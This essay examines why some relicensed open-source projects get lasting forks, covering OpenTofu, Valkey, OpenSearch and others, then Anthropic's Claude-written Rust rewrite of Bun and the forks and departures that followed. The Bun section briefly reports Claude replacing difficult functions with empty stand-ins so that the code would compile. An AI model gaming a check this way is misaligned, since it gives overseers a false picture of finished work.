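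OpenTofu has released new versions steadily, with three main ones in 2024 and three more in 2025. Version 1.7 added encryption for the state file, which records everything the tool has created and often contains passwords. InfoQ (2025) described version 1.10, released in June 2025, as the largest divergence from Terraform until then. Version 1.13, released in September 2026, added an experimental checker for configuration files and a new way to share values and functions between projects, according to Linuxiac's *OpenTofu 1.13 IaC Tool Brings Windows ARM64 Support, Smarter Planning* (2026). Releasebot's *OpenTofu Release Notes* lists fixes for both 1.13 and the older 1.12 on 5 November 2026. Users of a fork need this maintenance more than new features, and a fork that was losing its staff would probably stop maintaining the older version first.

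The staffing pledge runs until at least 2028. Enough people have clearly worked on OpenTofu to keep it going, even if there were fewer than the companies promised. In April 2025, OpenTofu also joined the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, at the "sandbox" level, the usual starting point for new projects (Masiero, *Terraform competitor OpenTofu joins the CNCF in sandbox status*).

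The number of people using OpenTofu is harder to estimate. InfoQ reported almost 10 million downloads from GitHub by mid-2025, and the developers thought the total from all sources was probably well over 20 million. But automated systems often download a tool again for each job, so one company can account for thousands of downloads. A 2025 survey by the cloud-management company Firefly, as reported by AlgeriaTech's *The IaC Landscape Has Never Been More Contested*, found that 12% of organisations used OpenTofu and 27% planned to. Only about 5% had moved completely. Survey respondents often say they plan to switch tools and then don't, so the 5% is the safer guide to how many have left Terraform.

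Valkey spread faster because cloud providers and Linux distributions made the switch for their users. AWS, Google Cloud, Heroku and DigitalOcean all offer it as a hosted service. Linux distributions, which package software for their users to install, replaced Redis with Valkey in their catalogues, according to Linuxiac's *Welcome Back to the Open-Source Family, Redis* (2025). Someone who installs a cache from one of those catalogues may get Valkey without having thought about licences.

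In 2026 AWS's *Valkey turns two* reported that Valkey, the Redis fork, had more than 225 contributors and more than 100 million downloads of its Docker package, 17 times as many as a year earlier. AWS is one of Valkey's main backers, so it has an interest in presenting the numbers favorably. The Stack's *Redis reverts to open-source* had reported over 700 contributors in May 2025. The higher number probably includes people who worked on Redis before the split, because a fork inherits the original project's contribution history. Valkey (2026) reported a new version, 8.1, in 2025 and a bundle of modules that add search, a filter for large datasets and support for JSON, a common data format.

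Redis nevertheless remains much better known. JetBrains surveyed programmers who use Django, a Python framework for building websites, and found that 53% used Redis as their cache and 7% used Valkey. Redis stayed firmly ahead in popularity throughout 2025, according to Linuxiac's *Oracle, MySQL, and SQL Server Remain the World’s Most Popular Databases*. Redgate (2026) listed it among the databases with notable gains in the first half of 2026.

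Such surveys may undercount the fork, because the two programs accept the same commands and people tend to call both Redis. The company told ITPro in 2024 that a large American customer had just found out that the "Redis" it had used for years was a Google service. Still, confusion over names can't explain all of a gap as wide as 53% to 7%. Many people stayed with Redis because the 2024 licence didn't restrict what they did or because they had no reason to look at it.

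### How much work it takes to switch

Each fork began as an exact copy of the owner's last open version, so at first switching meant little more than installing a program with a different name. After that, the owner and the fork both add features, and switching gets harder the more of the owner's new features a user has adopted.

env0, one of the founders of the OpenTofu fork, says in its migration guide that files written for Terraform 1.5, the last open-source series, or earlier are virtually guaranteed to work unchanged in OpenTofu. Anyone who has used features from Terraform 1.6 or later needs to check each one. A team also has to switch together, because the two tools record different checksums for the plug-ins they download, and colleagues who use different tools on the same project get errors.

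Fidelity Investments has described one of the largest moves from Terraform to OpenTofu. It had more than 2,000 applications using Terraform or OpenTofu, with over 50,000 state files and about four million cloud resources. Humphries interviewed David Jackson, the vice-president in charge of the work, for *Fidelity Investments Shares Its Migration Story from Terraform to OpenTofu*. Jackson's team first moved one internal application to OpenTofu, through to production, then persuaded the heaviest users to switch. About 70% of the company had moved by the time OpenTofu became the default. Jackson said that changing the command was trivial and that the difficult parts were version control, approval rules and the automated systems around it. Many projects moved without any work by their own developers because they used shared systems that Fidelity's central team could update in one place.

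Fidelity's case is good evidence that OpenTofu could do Terraform's job at very large scale about two years after the split. It is a favourable example, though, because Humphries helps to run OpenTofu and published the interview on its site, and few companies have a central team that could do what Fidelity's did.

*Valkey Details*, part of DigitalOcean's documentation, still described Valkey as a drop-in replacement for Redis in August 2026. That is accurate for ordinary caching, but less so for users of Redis 8, which came out in May 2025 with vector sets, a new data type for finding similar items. Valkey has its own search module, but a program written for vector sets would need changes. Similarly, moving from Elasticsearch 7.10 to OpenSearch was fairly simple in 2021, but each later year of Elastic's work gave users more to lose by leaving.

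People who worry about a tool's owner therefore do best to decide early whether to leave, or to avoid the newest features while they wait. Users of a neglected tool have no licence change to alert them, so they may keep adopting new features until leaving is difficult.

### Why Elastic and Redis reopened their code

Elastic announced on 29 August 2024 that it would add the AGPL as a third licence for Elasticsearch. Redis did the same on 1 May 2025, starting with Redis 8. These additions made both programs open source again, three and a half years after Elastic first changed its licence and 13 months after Redis did. HashiCorp has kept the BSL. IBM agreed to buy the company for $6.4 billion in April 2024 and completed the purchase in February 2025, according to Voss. OpenSource Risk Experts' *HashiCorp and IBM*, updated in June 2026, confirms that IBM had not reversed the licence change.

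Elastic and Redis, the two owners that returned to open-source licenses, described their return as following from the success of their earlier license changes rather than as a concession to the forks. Elastic wrote that its change had been painful but "it worked". Customers had been confused about Amazon's service, and after three years Amazon was fully invested in a product with a different name. Elastic also wrote that it had known a fork would follow. Redis's chief executive, Trollope (2025), wrote in *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license* that the company's change "achieved our goal", because AWS and Google now maintained their own fork.

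If these accounts are true, a fork was part of what the owners wanted, so the threat of one could hardly have deterred them. The owners also lost little by reopening the code once the cloud companies had left. But both companies wrote their explanations afterwards, and both had good reason to present a retreat as a plan that had worked.

Other evidence suggests that the forks put pressure on the companies, particularly Redis. It lost every regular outside contributor and its place in many Linux distributions. Linuxiac argued that losing its place in the distributions mattered a great deal, because millions of developers had found Redis as the default option. Trollope also admitted that the license change had hurt the company's relationship with its community, which is more than Elastic conceded.

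Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created Redis, returned to the company in November 2024. *Redis is open source again* (Willison, 2025) quotes his account of the decision to adopt the AGPL. He raised the idea soon after rejoining and learned that colleagues had been discussing it for a long time. This makes it less likely that Valkey's growth in early 2025 was the whole explanation. Sanfilippo also had a personal reason to push for the change, because he had written the vector sets code and wanted it to be open source.

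HashiCorp had less to regain, because it had lost almost no contributors and the companies behind OpenTofu were the competitors it had meant to restrict. This fits the idea that a fork puts pressure on an owner when it takes away people the owner wanted to keep. But Elastic lost no contributors and still reopened its code, so three cases aren't enough to settle the question. Even if HashiCorp keeps its current license, the first BSL version of Terraform will become open source in the second half of 2027, when its four-year term runs out. OpenTofu will then be free to copy that version's features, which will be four years old.

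Neither Elastic nor Redis restored its old permissive licence. Some companies avoid all AGPL software because of its rule on sharing modified code, and they can get the permissive terms only from the forks, OpenSearch and Valkey.

An owner that reopens its code under the AGPL can also still have an advantage over its fork, because it can use the fork's code more freely than the fork can use its code. The BSD licence allows Redis to adopt improvements from Valkey. If Valkey took code from Redis 8, it would have to distribute the combined program under the AGPL and give up the BSD terms it was set up to protect. The same is true of Elasticsearch and OpenSearch.

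### Whether relicensing paid

The owners said they needed the new licences to protect their businesses. RedMonk (2024), a firm that analyses the software industry, examined whether business improved afterwards at the four companies that had relicensed their software and published accounts: MongoDB, Elastic, HashiCorp and Confluent, which sells software for moving data between systems. Redis was not included because it is privately owned.

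Revenue rose after each license change, but no faster than before. MongoDB's value grew enormously after 2018, Elastic's grew moderately, and HashiCorp's fell. None of the four companies was profitable in August 2024. RedMonk found no clear link between leaving open source and a company's value.

This is weak evidence in either direction. HashiCorp had only a year of results after its change, and Confluent relicensed before it went public, so there was nothing earlier to compare. Stock markets also moved a great deal in those years for unrelated reasons. Nobody knows how the companies would have done without relicensing. If Amazon had been about to take many of Elastic's customers, growing at the old rate would have been a good result. RedMonk disclosed that Elastic, HashiCorp and MongoDB were paying clients, though the finding is not favorable to them.

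RedMonk's analysis weakens the argument that relicensing rescues a struggling company. But it can't show whether a fork will cost a tool's owner money, because MongoDB, the company that did best, never faced a lasting fork.

### Scoring the three forks

| Fork | Still maintained under an open licence? | Can users move cheaply? | Did the owner reverse the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSearch | Yes, with version 3.0 in 2025 | Fairly cheaply in 2021, less so for users of later Elasticsearch versions | Partly, after three and a half years |
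| OpenTofu | Yes, with fixes in November 2026 | Yes from Terraform 1.5 or earlier; later features need checking | No |
| Valkey | Yes, and many clouds and Linux distributions supply it | Yes for ordinary caching, less so for users of Redis 8 features | Partly, after 13 months |

The first column is the most encouraging, but each fork had at least one backer that would have lost a product if nobody had carried on the open version. Amazon sold a search service, OpenTofu's founders sold Terraform platforms, and several cloud companies sold hosted Redis. Their customers could then use the fork without maintaining anything themselves.

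In the third column, "partly" is a judgement that depends on the user. Someone who runs an unmodified copy of Redis inside their own company has lost nothing compared with 2023, and could reasonably call the reversal complete. A company that sells a closed product containing Redis would call it a failure, because the change was never reversed for that company and Valkey solved its problem instead.

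## Why do most relicensed projects get no lasting fork?

Only five of the roughly 18 relicensed projects that Foster counted in 2024 had lasting forks. Three were Elasticsearch, Terraform and Redis. The others were Elastic's charting tool Kibana, which Amazon copied to make OpenSearch Dashboards, and HashiCorp's Vault, a program for storing passwords and keys, whose fork is OpenBao. All five forks resulted from decisions by three companies.

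### The count up to 2026

In *Why Memory Components Fail*, Dmitrenko (2026) tracked 105 databases and other data and AI tools from January 2018 to May 2026. Fifteen of them moved from an open-source licence to a source-available one, and Dmitrenko lists forks of only three of those: Elasticsearch, Terraform and Redis. Dmitrenko also lists Trino, which split from the query engine Presto in 2019 over who ran the project, not over a licence change.

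Dmitrenko also recorded 13 cases in which an owner narrowed its open version without changing the licence. MinIO, for example, moved the graphical interface of its storage server into a commercial product. The catalogue shows no fork after any of these changes. *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability* (Foster, 2026) describes a fork outside the catalogue that did follow such a change. Perforce, which owns the server-configuration tool Puppet, kept the licence but stopped developing and releasing Puppet in public, which led to a fork called OpenVox. An AI lab could do the same to a developer tool, so Puppet may be a better precedent for uv or Bun than Redis is.

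Events of both kinds have become more common, rising from about 2.7 a year in 2018–2020 to about 4.2 a year since 2024. The numbers are small, and some of the 105 projects didn't exist at the start of the period, which would explain part of the rise.

Both counts leave out some forks. Akka, a toolkit for writing programs that run across many machines, moved to the BSL in 2022, and the Apache Software Foundation hosts a fork of it called Pekko. The owner of Emby, a home media server, closed its source code in 2018, and volunteers have developed a fork, Jellyfin, ever since. The website builder October CMS has a fork called Winter, and the help-desk program OTRS has one called Znuny.

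These four bring the total to nine, but they also add to the number of relicensings. Neither list is complete, so an exact percentage would be misleading. Probably under half of relicensed projects have a lasting fork. Among the relicensed infrastructure tools that Dmitrenko studied, about a fifth do.

### How forks fare in general

There is much more research on forks in general than on forks that follow a relicensing. *A Comprehensive Study of Software Forks* (Robles and González-Barahona, 2012) drew its 220 forks from about 1,500 Wikipedia pages. Zhou and colleagues' GitHub sample also includes obscure forks, since a project needed only three stars, GitHub's equivalent of a "like", to qualify. The second column of figures covers the 14,254 forks they found whose original projects were still active at the time.

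| Outcome | Well-known forks, 2011 | GitHub forks of active projects, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Both projects continued | 43.6% | 5% |
| The fork outlived the original | 29.8% | 51% |
| The original outlived the fork | 13.8% | 44% |
| Both ended | 8.7% | Not counted separately |
| The fork merged back | 3.2% | Not counted separately |

Zhou and colleagues swap two figures in their summary of the older study, giving 13.8% as the share of forks that outlived the original. The correct share is 29.8%.

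The high survival rate in the older study should be discounted somewhat. Of the 65 forks that outlived the original, 44 had taken over a project that had already stopped or seemed about to. Without those, the fork ended first in 30 cases and the original in 21. This comparison, which slightly favours the owner, is more relevant because an owner that relicenses a product is usually still developing it. Robles and González-Barahona also counted a project as active if it had shown any sign of work since mid-2010, so forks made in the year before the study were almost certain to be counted as active.

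The difference between 43.6% and 5% is mostly due to which forks each study's methods could detect. Two versions of the same program can both continue if each has enough users, as Elasticsearch and OpenSearch do. Most projects on GitHub have one or two developers, and after a fork, one side usually loses interest. Neither study provides much evidence about relicensing. Robles and González-Barahona attribute only 24 of their forks to legal issues, a category that also includes trademarks and encryption laws, and they don't report outcomes by cause.

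Two other studies looked at what happens to failed or abandoned projects. *Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail* (2017) concluded that people rarely use forks to continue a failed project. The typical failed project it studied had 400 forks on GitHub, but even the most popular of those forks usually had very few stars. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) examined 1,932 popular GitHub projects and classed 315 as abandoned. New core developers had taken over and saved 128 of those, or 41%.

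Taking over a project can be easier than forking it, because the new maintainers may get to keep its name, users and place in the package registry. But a takeover requires the old owner's cooperation. If an AI lab neglected a tool and refused to hand it over, outsiders could only fork it, which people seldom do.

Even forks that last tend to develop separately from the original project. In Zhou and colleagues' data, 11,777 of the 14,254 forks, or 83%, exchanged no changes with the upstream project in either direction. The true figure is somewhat lower, because a developer can copy a change in ways the analysis doesn't detect. In *Variant Forks* (2022), John Businge and colleagues surveyed 105 maintainers of active forks and confirmed that little code passes between forks and their upstream projects.

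Forks of permissively licensed tools can copy the owner's new code, unlike forks of source-available projects, but the evidence suggests that most don't keep doing so for long. A fork of uv or Bun that offered everything in the original plus a few improvements would be unusual.

### What users of MongoDB, CockroachDB and Sentry did instead

When a project changes its licence and no fork appears, users can accept the new terms, pay for a different licence, stay on an old version or move to another product. Dmitrenko's catalogue records what owners did but not how users responded, so the evidence on users is piecemeal.

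MongoDB began the recent wave of relicensing in October 2018, when it moved its database from the AGPL to the SSPL (RedMonk, *OSS*, 2025). Goodwin calls the SSPL a carbon copy of the AGPL except for the section on software offered as a service. A company that only kept its own data in MongoDB could accept the new terms without changing anything. Most such companies seem to have done so, since MongoDB's revenue continued to rise.

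Staying on an old version was a poor option from the start, because MongoDB also put the new licence on its later fixes for older versions. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux to businesses, dropped MongoDB from its latest release. Amazon, the company most likely to pay for a fork, instead introduced its own database, DocumentDB, in January 2019. It accepted MongoDB's commands, so customers could switch without rewriting much of their software. FerretDB, an open-source program, later did something similar on top of the older database PostgreSQL.

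Amazon may have avoided forking MongoDB because the last open version was under the AGPL. Any company that modified that version and sold it as a service would have had to offer its customers the modified source code under the same licence. Elasticsearch and Redis were under permissive licences, so cloud companies could combine forks of them with private code. ScyllaDB, another database, left the AGPL in December 2024, and Dmitrenko lists no fork of it either.

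If this explanation is right, copyleft has a drawback for users. An owner with contributor agreements can still relicense a copyleft project, and the companies with the most money are then less interested in the version left behind. The GPL didn't prevent the forks of Emby and OTRS, but the developers of those forks had less need to keep their changes private.

Cockroach Labs moved CockroachDB, a database that spreads data across many machines, from Apache 2.0 to the BSL in 2019 and to a fully proprietary licence in November 2024. The 2019 change barred other companies from selling CockroachDB as a hosted service. No large cloud company was doing that, so few people had a reason to object.

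The second change affected far more users, because companies with annual revenue above $10 million now had to pay. But by then it was harder to start a fork. Under the BSL, each CockroachDB release became open source after three years, so the newest version that anyone could fork freely in late 2024 was about three years old. Oxide, which builds CockroachDB into the servers it sells, chose to stay on an older release and maintain it for its own use, which solved the problem for Oxide but not for other users.

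An owner that tightens its terms gradually may face less resistance than one that does it all at once. The first step hurts too few people to produce a fork, and by the time later steps hurt enough, the last open version is out of date.

Sentry, whose software records errors in running programs, moved from an open-source licence to the BSL in 2019. In November 2023 it replaced the BSL with its own Functional Source License, which bans use of the code in competing products and makes each version open source after two years. *Finally FOSS*, a website that tracks these conversions, recorded that a two-year-old version of the budgeting app monetr moved from Sentry's licence to MIT on 16 November 2026.

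Someone who insists on open source can therefore run a two-year-old version of Sentry, without the security fixes made since. They can also switch to GlitchTip, a separate program that accepts error reports from the same client libraries. Companies that use Sentry to monitor their own software can accept the licence because it doesn't restrict that use. Customers of Sentry's hosted service never depended on the licence.

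Most of these license changes restricted competitors, which few users are. Other users could accept the new terms for free, while contributing to a fork would have taken a lot of work. CockroachDB's second change is the exception because it charged ordinary users, but many of them could simply pay.

### Conditions that help a fork survive

The Open Source Initiative's *Delayed Open Source Publication* (2024) lists when a relicensing leads to a viable fork among its questions for future research. The cases so far suggest that it helps to have a sponsor whose business the license change threatens, people who know the code, an interface that stays the same, a way to get releases to users, and a neutral organization to host the project.

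The evidence for all five is thin. Foster chose the three best-documented cases because they had produced forks that lasted. Attempts that collapsed within weeks leave little trace, so it is hard to tell whether they also had rich sponsors or experienced developers. Dmitrenko warns of a similar bias, since the rankings and lists behind that sample leave out projects that were quietly abandoned.

| Project | Last open licence | Companies with a business to lose | What followed |
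|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch | Apache 2.0 | Amazon | OpenSearch |
| Terraform | MPL | Spacelift, env0, Scalr, Harness and others | OpenTofu |
| Redis | BSD | Amazon, Google and other cloud companies | Valkey |
| Emby | GPL | None prominent | Jellyfin, developed by volunteers |
| MongoDB | AGPL | Companies that hosted it | Compatible rivals, no lasting fork |
| CockroachDB | Apache 2.0 | None prominent | No lasting fork |
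| Sentry | BSD | None prominent | No lasting fork |
| Vagrant | MIT | None prominent | No lasting fork |

Lasting forks seem to need a sponsor whose business the new license threatens. HashiCorp's products offer the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because the company moved them all to the BSL on the same day in August 2023. The companies that sold Terraform services paid for a fork. Consul, which helps the parts of a large system find one another, and Vagrant, which sets up virtual machines on a programmer's own computer, got no well-known fork. Vagrant is the relicensed project most like uv and Bun, because programmers run it locally for free and few companies earn money from it. But it was past its peak by 2023, which could explain the lack of a fork just as well.

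The sponsor matters because a few people have to fund and maintain a fork that benefits everyone. If a hundred thousand programmers would each be slightly better off with an independent version, each can reasonably wait for somebody else to maintain it. Amazon didn't wait in 2021, because losing its search service would have cost it more than paying for the whole fork.

MongoDB shows that a threatened company may write a replacement instead of forking. Jellyfin shows that a fork can survive without a company behind it, but a home media server suits volunteers because many of its users enjoy working on it and a bad release does little harm. Employers expect more from the tool that installs their software, and probably wouldn't trust a fork that nobody was paid to fix.

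OpenTofu shows that a fork doesn't strictly need people who already know the code, though their experience does seem to save time. That advantage shrinks as newcomers learn. In Valkey's first six months, 18 of its 29 regular contributors had worked on Redis. Over the first full year, it had 52 regular contributors from 13 companies, and only 22 of them had worked on Redis, according to Foster's 2026 figures. Most had therefore learned the code through the fork.

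Outside contributors may be another source of experienced people. More than half of the 18 fork maintainers Zhou and colleagues interviewed had first tried to contribute to the original project, and forked it after its maintainers ignored them or rejected their changes. An owner that neglects a tool may therefore give future rivals experience with it, but only if outsiders were already contributing.

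A stable interface made it easy for users of Terraform and Redis to switch to the forks, as long as they avoided the owners' newest features. This compatibility can't explain why some projects get lasting forks and others don't, because every fork starts as an exact copy.

A stable interface can also make a fork unnecessary. Other developers knew MongoDB's commands and Sentry's client libraries well enough to build compatible products from scratch. This takes longer than copying code, but the developers can choose their own design and don't depend on the old licence. For a small tool with simple commands, a new program may serve users better than a fork.

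A fork needs a way to distribute its releases. Valkey reached users quickly through Linux distributions and cloud companies, while OpenTofu had to set up its own registry of plug-ins. Robles and González-Barahona pointed out that the version-control system Git gives everyone a project's complete history, but that bug trackers and mailing lists are still difficult to copy.

Dropping a project from a distributor's catalogue isn't enough to produce a fork. MongoDB disappeared from Red Hat's standard catalogue in 2019, and nobody forked the AGPL version to replace it. Distributors can spread a fork very quickly, but only once somebody else is maintaining it.

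A fork can last without a neutral foundation, as OpenSearch did while Amazon owned it. But companies have little reason to assign paid engineers to a project that a rival owns, and few outsiders worked regularly on OpenSearch during that time.

Foster's 2026 talk compares how many GitHub stars and copies each project gained, as a rough measure of use. People went on using both the originals and the forks, and the originals lost some of their following. The loss was larger for Terraform and Redis, whose forks began in a foundation, than for Elasticsearch. The comparison can't separate the foundation's effect from other differences between the cases. Valkey, the Redis fork, also had experienced contributors and the backing of cloud companies. Any company willing to pay for a fork can also ask a foundation to host it.

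## Did forking help users who disliked Anthropic's rewrite of Bun?

Anthropic has kept its promise to leave Bun under the MIT licence. But in May 2026, five months after Anthropic bought Bun, the Bun team replaced its 535,496 lines of Zig, a low-level programming language, with Rust. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the new code in 11 days. Some users left because of the rewrite, and a few programmers forked the last Zig version. None of those forks seems to have become a working replacement for Bun. Developers who left have moved to Node.js or built their own runtime.

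### Why Bun's team left Zig

Jarred Sumner, Bun's founder, was tired of recurring memory bugs. JavaScript frees memory automatically, but Zig programmers have to free it themselves. Bun is a Zig program that runs JavaScript, so its developers had to keep track of both systems at once. Freeing memory too early can crash a program, and never freeing it slowly uses up the machine's memory. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) listed 13 bugs of this general kind that the team had fixed in a single release.

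Rust's compiler rejects most code that uses memory after freeing it, and Rust programs free memory automatically when they finish with it. The team had planned to stay with Zig and enforce stricter rules about which code frees which memory. Sumner didn't want to do this because the helper code it required was clumsier than Rust and offered no guarantees.

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, disagreed about the cause of Bun's bugs. Kelley (2026) argued in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* that programmers get rid of bugs mainly by spending time on them, as the developers of the Zig database TigerBeetle do, and that Bun's team had rushed from one feature to the next. Sumner conceded that other Zig projects don't have Bun's bugs.

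The old Zig code did have memory bugs, whoever was at fault. In a forum thread about one of the forks, a programmer who had searched the code with special tools reported finding about 50 new ones.

### How Claude wrote the Rust version

Sumner wanted a mechanical port, which changes a program's language but keeps its structure and behaviour. He and Claude spent about three hours working out how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and Claude wrote a guide from the results. A second document recorded how long the program needed each piece of memory. After a trial on three of the 1,448 Zig files, Claude translated the rest.

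At the peak, 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote a piece of code, two others reviewed it for faults, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not the writer's reasoning, because Sumner had found that a model tends to favor accepting its own code.

The work had several false starts. Some copies of Claude ran Git commands that interfered with other copies' work. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced some difficult functions with empty stand-ins. Each time, Sumner changed the instructions and let the process continue instead of repairing the code by hand.

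The port depended on Bun's existing tests. They are written in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript, so the team could run the same tests on the Zig and Rust versions. On Linux, about 60,000 tests made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the Rust code on 14 May, after every test had passed on all six platforms, and reported that nobody had skipped or deleted any. He estimated that three engineers would have needed a year to do the same work by hand, with no time for bug fixes or new features.

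### How it reached users

The last Zig release of Bun, version 1.3.14, came out on 12 May. Claude Code switched to the Rust version on 17 June, but other users had to install a test build to get it before the first stable release, Bun 1.4, on 20 August. In July, Willison (2026) checked whether Claude Code was using the Rust version by searching the copy on his computer. It contained Bun 1.4.0, which had no stable public release yet, and the names of 563 Rust source files.

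Putting the new version into Claude Code exposed it to heavy use before ordinary Bun users had to rely on it. Sumner reported that Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux and otherwise "barely anyone noticed".

Bun's other users waited 100 days for a stable release. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, found that before that wait, Bun had not gone a month without one since 2022. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, listed the release dates the team had announced and missed, starting with 7 July. Piirainen, who had moved all his development to Bun, wrote that he still cared about it but that the team had stopped giving real dates.

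### What critics objected to

The merged change added over a million lines. Someone reading 500 lines an hour, eight hours a day, would need about 250 working days to read it all. Sumner said he had read a lot of the code alongside the Zig original and had checked that the AI reviewers were catching differences between the two.

Kelley asked why the Zig version had so many bugs if the tests could catch everything. That is a good objection to the claim that the tests proved the new code correct. But a port only needs to behave like the old program, and tests are better at checking that. They still missed some differences. By July the team knew of 19 bugs that the port had introduced, and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but works differently. In one case, Rust removed a line from release builds that Zig had always run, and the feature that updates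 a web page while a programmer edits it stopped working for some projects.

According to Browne (2026) in the video *I wish this was clickbait*, Charlie Marsh, the creator of uv, asked Sumner whether he was trading 200 known issues for an unknown number of unknown ones. Others thought the process was careful enough. *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) called it engineering that used AI "as a multiplier" and cited the trial run, the hostile reviewers and the tests on several platforms.

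A second objection was that the new code gives up much of Rust's protection. Programmers can mark a block of Rust as "unsafe", which lets it do things the compiler can't check. Browne counted 13,044 uses of the keyword in the unfinished port and 73 in uv, which had about half as much Rust code.

The comparison is a little unfair, because Bun contains a JavaScript engine and other libraries written in C and C++, and Rust code needs an unsafe block to call them. Sumner wrote that about 4% of the Rust code was inside such blocks, and that most blocks were a single line. None of the old Zig code had Rust's compiler checks, and the team can now search for the risky parts and reduce them. But a mistake in that 4% can still corrupt memory that the rest of the program uses and cause crashes.

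Critics also worried about who would maintain the code. On 9 July, Bun's repository had 1,277 open proposals from "robobun", the account through which Claude submits changes, and Lockwood counted 2,475 on 27 July. Claude was proposing changes much faster than the team was accepting them. Many of the proposals may never go in, so the backlog doesn't show that the released code is bad. In the month before version 1.4, robobun made about 15,800 commits and Sumner made 790, according to Piirainen. People were still involved, though, and Lockwood found that Anthropic's employees did more work on the Rust code after the merge.

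Bun had already been drifting away from the Zig project, which bans AI-written contributions. Loris Cro of the Zig Software Foundation, as summarised by Willison (2026) in *9 posts tagged “bun”*, explains that reviewing a newcomer's code helps develop a future contributor, and that this benefit is lost if an AI wrote the code. Bun's team had made Bun compile four times faster with its own fork of the Zig compiler, but didn't offer the change to Zig because of the ban. A Zig developer said the project would have rejected it anyway for technical reasons.

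Bun had also donated $60,000 a year to the foundation. Kelley wrote that the payments stopped after Anthropic bought Bun, and that the Zig team was relieved the relationship had ended.

### Whether Bun got better

Most of the measurements come from Bun's own team. In Sumner's tests, the Rust version handled web requests 3% to 5% faster. A program that bundled a small project 2,000 times used 609 MB of memory, down from 6,745 MB, because the old version leaked about 3 MB each time. According to Bun (2026), version 1.4 fixed over 2,900 issues and passed 1,517 more of Node.js's own tests than version 1.3. Four Signals (2026) reported a separate benchmark in which scripts started in 4.2 milliseconds, down from 10.5.

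Kelley replied that many of these gains had little to do with Rust. Zig had long supported the compiler technique that Sumner credited for the extra speed, and the team could have made the program smaller without changing languages. He is probably right about some of the gains, but users get them whatever caused them.

There is less evidence about crashes, and nobody seems to have published an independent count from before and after the rewrite. Prisma, a database company, told Sumner that the Rust version had fixed its memory leaks. *Bun compatibility*, part of the documentation for the AI agent OpenClaw, lists several faults in Bun 1.4.3, including one that can leave database files in use after a program has closed them. It isn't clear whether these faults predate the rewrite.

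Browne had predicted that the team would fix whatever affected Claude Code and leave other users' problems for later, and said this was already happening with package management bugs. The large gain in Node.js compatibility is evidence against the stronger form of this worry, because most of it helps people who run ordinary servers. Anthropic also has a reason to care how people judge the rewrite, because it is a good advertisement for its model.

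### Buz, Cruller and OpenClaw's fork

Buz is the fork that aims to give unhappy Bun users a drop-in replacement. Its author, who posts as jazzzooo, started from the last commit before the rewrite. In July 2026, jazzzooo wrote in *Buz* that the fork was "nowhere near ready for production".

According to Buz's README, the fork runs only on Linux computers with Intel-type processors, fails some of Bun's tests and contains many known security holes. Its copy of the JavaScript engine also lacks the latest security fixes. But the author removed 11,000 lines of dead code and cut the time to rebuild Bun after a small edit to under a second. This supports the Zig developers' complaint that Bun could have had fast builds without leaving Zig.

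A forum participant suggested first finding out whether enough people wanted to maintain a fork. The participant doubted that enough did, and wrote that most forks like this one "die from the maintenance burden".

Cruller has a smaller aim. It removes the package manager, bundler, test runner and most other tools for programmers from Bun 1.3.14, leaving a runtime for finished server programs. *Cruller* explains that one person couldn't maintain everything that Bun's team did. Programmers would still use the full Bun to write their software, and even building Cruller requires a copy of Bun. Cruller therefore reduces dependence on Anthropic's version in production but doesn't end it.

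Cruller, which dropped most of Bun's features, was 18% smaller than Bun 1.3.14. By Sumner's July figures, the complete Rust version of Bun had shrunk to about 70 MB on Linux, slightly less than Cruller's 73 MB.

The fork with real users is OpenClaw's patched copy of Bun, which is included in its desktop apps. The patches solve specific problems, such as how Bun controls a terminal and which open files it passes to the programs it starts, and have nothing to do with dislike of Rust. OpenClaw also supports the latest standard Bun, and still recommends Node.js to people who install it without the desktop app.

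| Fork | Aim | Where it runs | Who maintains it | Releases and users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buz | Replace all of Bun | Linux | One author | No production release, no known users |
| Cruller | Run finished server programs | Linux | One author | Work in progress, no known users |
| OpenClaw's fork | Fix faults that affect OpenClaw | macOS and Linux, with Windows support partly built | The OpenClaw project | Ships inside OpenClaw's desktop apps |

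Replies to the two announcements mention another fork of the Zig version, called Home, whose developers are also translating the JavaScript engine into Zig. Buz and Cruller will do little to satisfy people who object to AI-written code in principle, since both authors used AI. For now, Buz accepts only contributions made with AI help, and rejects any in which OpenAI's or Anthropic's best model can find a fault.

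### What other dependents did

The rival coding agent OpenCode began reducing its dependence on Bun before the rewrite. Its March 2026 release notes, *github anomalyco/opencode v1.2.19*, list basic functions, such as writing files and opening network connections, that its developers had switched from Bun's versions to Node.js's or their own. Browne reports that OpenCode's Dax Raad explained the change by saying that Node.js was more stable on Windows and easier to build into a desktop app, and that Bun's extra speed made little difference to OpenCode. Raad was also unsure about Bun's future.

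According to Brendonovich's *Moving OpenCode Desktop to Electron*, OpenCode's developers eventually removed every Bun-specific function from its server so that the desktop app could run on Node.js. Plugins that used those functions stopped working in the new app. Sumner still named OpenCode as a Bun user in July, so the rest of OpenCode may have moved off Bun more slowly.

A payments company that served more than 300 businesses also left. Its developers had run Bun in production without a major incident and had nothing against Rust. In *We Are Leaving Bun… For Now*, Caldeira objected to the speed of the change and to how poorly the Bun team had communicated it. He saw two choices, leaving or staying on an old Zig version without future fixes, and didn't mention a fork. He thought the company might well return once the new version had proved itself.

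The developer of Electrobun, a framework for building desktop apps, is the only one here who tried a fork and gave up on it. His changes to Bun worked, but he couldn't see himself maintaining them while Bun's code changed at "AI-lab agent speed". He couldn't just stay on an old Zig version of Bun either, because Bun's team hadn't chosen one for long-term support. According to Blackboard's *Cottontail, Electrobun 2.0, and Why I Decided to Jian-Yang Anthropic*, he used AI models to write a new runtime, Cottontail, and tested it until it passed all of Bun's and Node.js's tests. He then began removing what Electrobun didn't need.

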